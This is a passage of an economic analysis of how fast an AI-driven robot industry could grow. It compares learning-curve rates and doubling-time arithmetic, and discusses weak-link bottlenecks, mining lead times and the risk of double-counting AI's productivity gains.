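The three research-based rows draw on work by Bloom, Jones and colleagues, who divide the rate at which research productivity falls by the rate at which the technology improves. Research productivity is the improvement from each unit of research effort. For chips, it fell by 7% a year while the number of transistors on a chip grew by 35% a year, so the ratio is 7/35, or 0.2. To maintain this pace, research effort has to grow by 7% a year, doubling once for every five doublings in the number of transistors. For the whole economy, research productivity fell by about 5% a year and efficiency grew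 by about 1.5%, so the ratio is more than 3.

Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge the difference in a footnote. They assume that robot research will double whenever the robot stock does, because more robots provide more data and chances to experiment. This may be roughly right, but the forecast then depends on how fast research grows. If robots resemble the whole economy, halving their cost would take three doublings of research.

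| Doublings of research per doubling of robots | Doublings of robots needed to halve cost | Apparent learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 11% |
| 1 | 3 | 21% |
| 3 | 1 | 50% |

In an AI takeoff, research done on computers could easily grow faster than the robot stock, because companies can copy software much faster than they can build machines. But physical experiments could not outgrow the robot stock for long. The apparent learning rate for robots could therefore be almost anywhere in Davidson and Hadshar's range, even if engineers learned as much from each robot as before.

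Their range still holds without the Moore's law row, which they call an outlier. Without the three research-based rows, the table still has production records in which halving cost takes one to ten doublings, and a figure of one doubling for robots from the investment firm ARK Invest, which published no raw data. The production records include slower learning than the forecast allows, since the learning rate is only 7% if halving cost takes ten doublings.

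An analyst who mistook the 0.2 for a production figure would make a much larger error. Each doubling of the robot stock would then take 1/32 as long as the one before. If the first doubling took a year, the number of robots would become infinite less than two weeks after that doubling ended.

### Ten doublings of the robot stock

A simple example shows how much the learning rate matters. Let the first doubling take one year, and let each later doubling shorten in proportion to unit cost. At a learning rate of 20%, ten doublings, which multiply the robot stock by about 1,000, take

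1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁹ = (1 − 0.8¹⁰) / 0.2 = 4.5 years

Ten doublings would take ten years without any learning and 3.2 years at a learning rate of 30%. If AI instead leaves the learning rate at 20% but brings a one-time tenfold gain in learning per unit, cost drops by 52% at the start and each doubling takes 48% as long as it would without the gain. Ten doublings then take 2.1 years.

The shift saves more time than raising the learning rate to 30% because it shortens the first few doublings, which take up most of the total time. From the seventh doubling on, each doubling is quicker at a 30% learning rate than after the shift, but by then only a few months remain on either path. The learning rate would have to rise to about 47% to save as much time as the shift over ten doublings.

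This result depends on the shift being large and early. A 2.7-fold gain in learning per unit would save only as much time as the 30% learning rate. If the tenfold gain arrived after the third doubling, all ten doublings would take 3.4 years. The gain might also apply only to experience from robots made after AI takes over, in which case the first doubling would still take a full year and all ten would take 2.8 years.

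The slope matters more for how large the industry must become before it grows extremely fast. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times of a week. In the example, the robot stock has to grow about 210,000-fold to reach that speed at a 20% learning rate, 21,000-fold after the shift, and 2,200-fold at 30%. Starting from 100,000 robots, the stock would have to reach 21 billion, 2.1 billion and 220 million respectively. A shortage of materials or energy could keep the industry from reaching 21 billion robots but still allow 220 million.

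The example simplifies a great deal. It treats the robot stock as equal to cumulative production, so robots never wear out. It keeps cost constant during each doubling, which makes the 4.5 years about half a year too long. It also assumes that robots only make more robots and that no physical limit slows them. Davidson noted in reply to a comment that people now reinvest only about 20% of what the economy produces, and doublings would take five times as long if this continued. These assumptions can matter more than the learning rate, as the following totals for ten doublings show.

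| Assumption | 20% learning rate | 30% learning rate | 20% after a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 4.5 years | 3.2 years | 2.1 years |
| First doubling takes three years | 13.4 years | 9.7 years | 6.4 years |
| Only 20% of output is reinvested | 22.3 years | 16.2 years | 10.6 years |
| No doubling takes less than six months | 6.0 years | 5.7 years | 5.0 years |

The six-month limit comes from another comment on the forecast. A factory that runs on its own wind turbines can't copy itself faster than the turbines produce the energy needed to make new ones, which took about half a year in one Brazilian study. The commenter cited one to four years for solar panels. Another commenter replied that this limit applies only to current technology, since some plants that live on sunlight can double within days. Robot factories could also draw power from the existing grid early on.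 But if such a limit did apply, a higher learning rate would hardly matter.

### Why learning might jump

Davidson offered the tenfold gain as an intuition, not an estimate. The argument for a large jump starts with the supply of labor. Once a company has trained a capable AI system, it can run millions of copies, enough to study every machine and defect. The company can also share each lesson with all its factories at once.

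Irwin and Klenow found that chipmakers learned about a third as much from a rival's chip as from one of their own, which gives a rough idea of how much companies could gain by sharing lessons. At that rate, each company in an industry of ten equal companies would have the experience of four, counting its own and a third of each of the other nine's. Full sharing would raise this to ten, a 2.5-fold gain, which would lower cost by about a quarter at a 20% learning rate. To reach a tenfold gain, companies would also have to learn four times as much from each robot.

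AI might also make research more productive. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) compare three kinds of invention. The light bulb directly raised productivity growth only while workplaces were adopting it. The electric dynamo raised growth for longer because it led to a series of further improvements, including better factory layouts. The compound microscope helped scientists make other discoveries, which makes it an "invention of a method of invention". Baily and colleagues argue that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope.

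*The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026), a newer version of their argument by Baily, Byrne and colleagues, gives examples from several stages of research. Machine learning already predicts the properties of new alloys, which reduces the need for physical experiments, and generative models can fill gaps in data. Digital twins may let smaller organizations do research in fields such as materials science. Since 2023, about 60 public companies a quarter have mentioned AI in connection with research or invention.

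Baily and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. It mostly shows that researchers use AI, not that they discover more. They also cite a rise of about 50% in American patents related to AI, but those patents cover inventions in AI, which were not necessarily made with its help. The index reached its higher level by 2019, several years before ChatGPT was released.

Even an invention like the microscope may not permanently steepen the learning curve. In the framework of Bloom and colleagues, doubling research productivity once has the same effect as doubling research effort once. If each doubling of a technology's efficiency takes three doublings of effort, efficiency eventually ends up 26% higher than it otherwise would have been, and growth returns to its old rate. A tenfold rise in research productivity would cut cost by 54%, about as much as the tenfold gain in learning per unit. To steepen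 the curve permanently, AI would have to keep raising research productivity.

That could happen, since AI is still improving quickly. But Baily and colleagues warn that the benefits of earlier machine learning and other information technology may be fading, in which case generative AI would have to provide equal benefits just to maintain the recent trend. They also expect companies to need time to reorganize. Engineers had invented the transistor and the basic design of computers by the end of the 1940s, but the productivity surge that economists attribute to information technology came some fifty years later.

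### When the slowest input sets the pace

The main argument against a fast takeoff is that production depends on many inputs, and a very large supply of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the scarce inputs "weak links". If AI did some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

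where s is those tasks' share of total cost, and σ measures how easily more of one task can replace another. They use a σ of 0.3, which makes substitution difficult. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would add less than 1% to output. If AI did all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, output would rise by slightly less than a fifth.

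Under the same formula, if thinking work made up a third of a robot factory's costs, infinitely good AI would shorten a one-year doubling to about ten months. With a σ of 0.5, the doubling would take eight months, and with 0.75, less than four. The weak-links argument therefore depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured for a robot industry. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) find some support for weak links in how industries respond to changes in input prices. However, their study is a preliminary draft, and the pattern could also mean that companies have invested too little in reorganization.

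Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy in which automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. If machines keep improving at the pace typical of American business, annual growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Weak links therefore delay explosive growth but don't prevent it if every task is eventually automated. Jones (2026) similarly concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links.

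These dates are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, their lower limit on how much faster machines improve than workers across the whole business sector falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to weak links. The two groups also disagree about when automation will come. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, well above Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, because it forecasts earlier automation.

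Supporters of a fast takeoff can also reply that making robots doesn't require every task in the economy. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may do for decades include running a kindergarten class, caring for a patient with dementia and playing professional sports. None of these is needed to make a robot, so the robot stock could double every year while national income grew much more slowly. However, another of their examples, rewiring a renovated building, resembles the work of preparing a new factory.

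Robot production also has bottlenecks, such as the precision reducers in robots' joints. Davidson and Hadshar concede that one kind of machine or factory could hold back the whole industry if it gets cheaper more slowly than the rest. In the comments, one critic argued that land, capital and raw materials would become expensive once labor was cheap. Davidson answered that the estimate of the first doubling already covers the cost of materials, since new mines are part of what the world's capital produces. He added that people have always found ways around shortages, and that a larger supply of labor and machines would help them do so again.

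The critic replied that the problem was the time it takes to open a mine. Exploration and feasibility studies take over ten years, planning and permits another 1.8 years, and construction 2.6. The last two stages alone take almost as long as all ten doublings in the basic example at a 20% learning rate. AI could speed up the planning and robots could speed up the digging, but anyone who forecasts that the robot stock will double every few months has to explain where the metal will come from. Another commenter judged from past growth that a resource bottleneck would be surprising during the economy's next tenfold expansion, but not particularly surprising during a thousandfold one. Because the robot stock starts so small, it could grow a thousandfold well before the economy did.

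Physical experiments also limit growth, because they need the same machines that the industry is trying to multiply. Davidson and Hadshar expect some technologies to speed up only after the industrial explosion has begun, because there won't be enough equipment to run the experiments earlier. If a tenfold gain in learning required 20% of all robots and machines for experiments, each doubling would take 25% longer. Ten doublings would then take 2.7 years instead of 2.1, still much less than the 4.5 years they would take without the gain. Experiments would have to use about half of all capacity to cancel the benefit.

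Companies could afford such an experiment, but the results might come too late. At a 20% learning rate, every doubling from the seventh on takes less than the 120 days a wafer may spend in a fab, so the industry would more than double again with the old design before engineers had the results.

### Counting AI's gain only once

AI can speed up growth in this kind of forecast through cheap labor that shortens the first doubling and through extra learning that lowers cost. An analyst can easily count the same improvement twice. Davidson and Hadshar's first doubling time of about a year already assumes that AI runs factories considerably better than people do. Better-run factories have less scrap, shorter waits and smoother workflows, and learning curves have always included these improvements.

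Suppose that the first doubling would take two years with today's methods, and that AI's better methods cut this to one. A tenfold gain in learning per unit would cut cost by 52%, which would also roughly halve the doubling time. If that gain is the same improvement described another way, the one-year figure already includes it, and ten doublings take 4.5 years. An analyst who starts from one year and then adds the tenfold gain counts the improvement twice and gets 2.1 years. That answer would be right only if the tenfold gain came on top of everything already included in the one-year figure.

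An analyst can make the same mistake with research. The 39% learning rate in the earlier two-factor example already includes the benefit of computation. Adding that benefit again as a separate effect of AI research would raise the rate to 54% and cut the time for ten doublings from 2.5 years to 1.9.

One way to avoid this is to count as labor only what AI would contribute with today's methods, such as cheaper hours and night shifts, and to count every better method as learning. Without the allowance for better management, the first doubling would then take about two years. With a tenfold gain in learning, the first doubling would take just under one year, and ten doublings would take 4.3 years.
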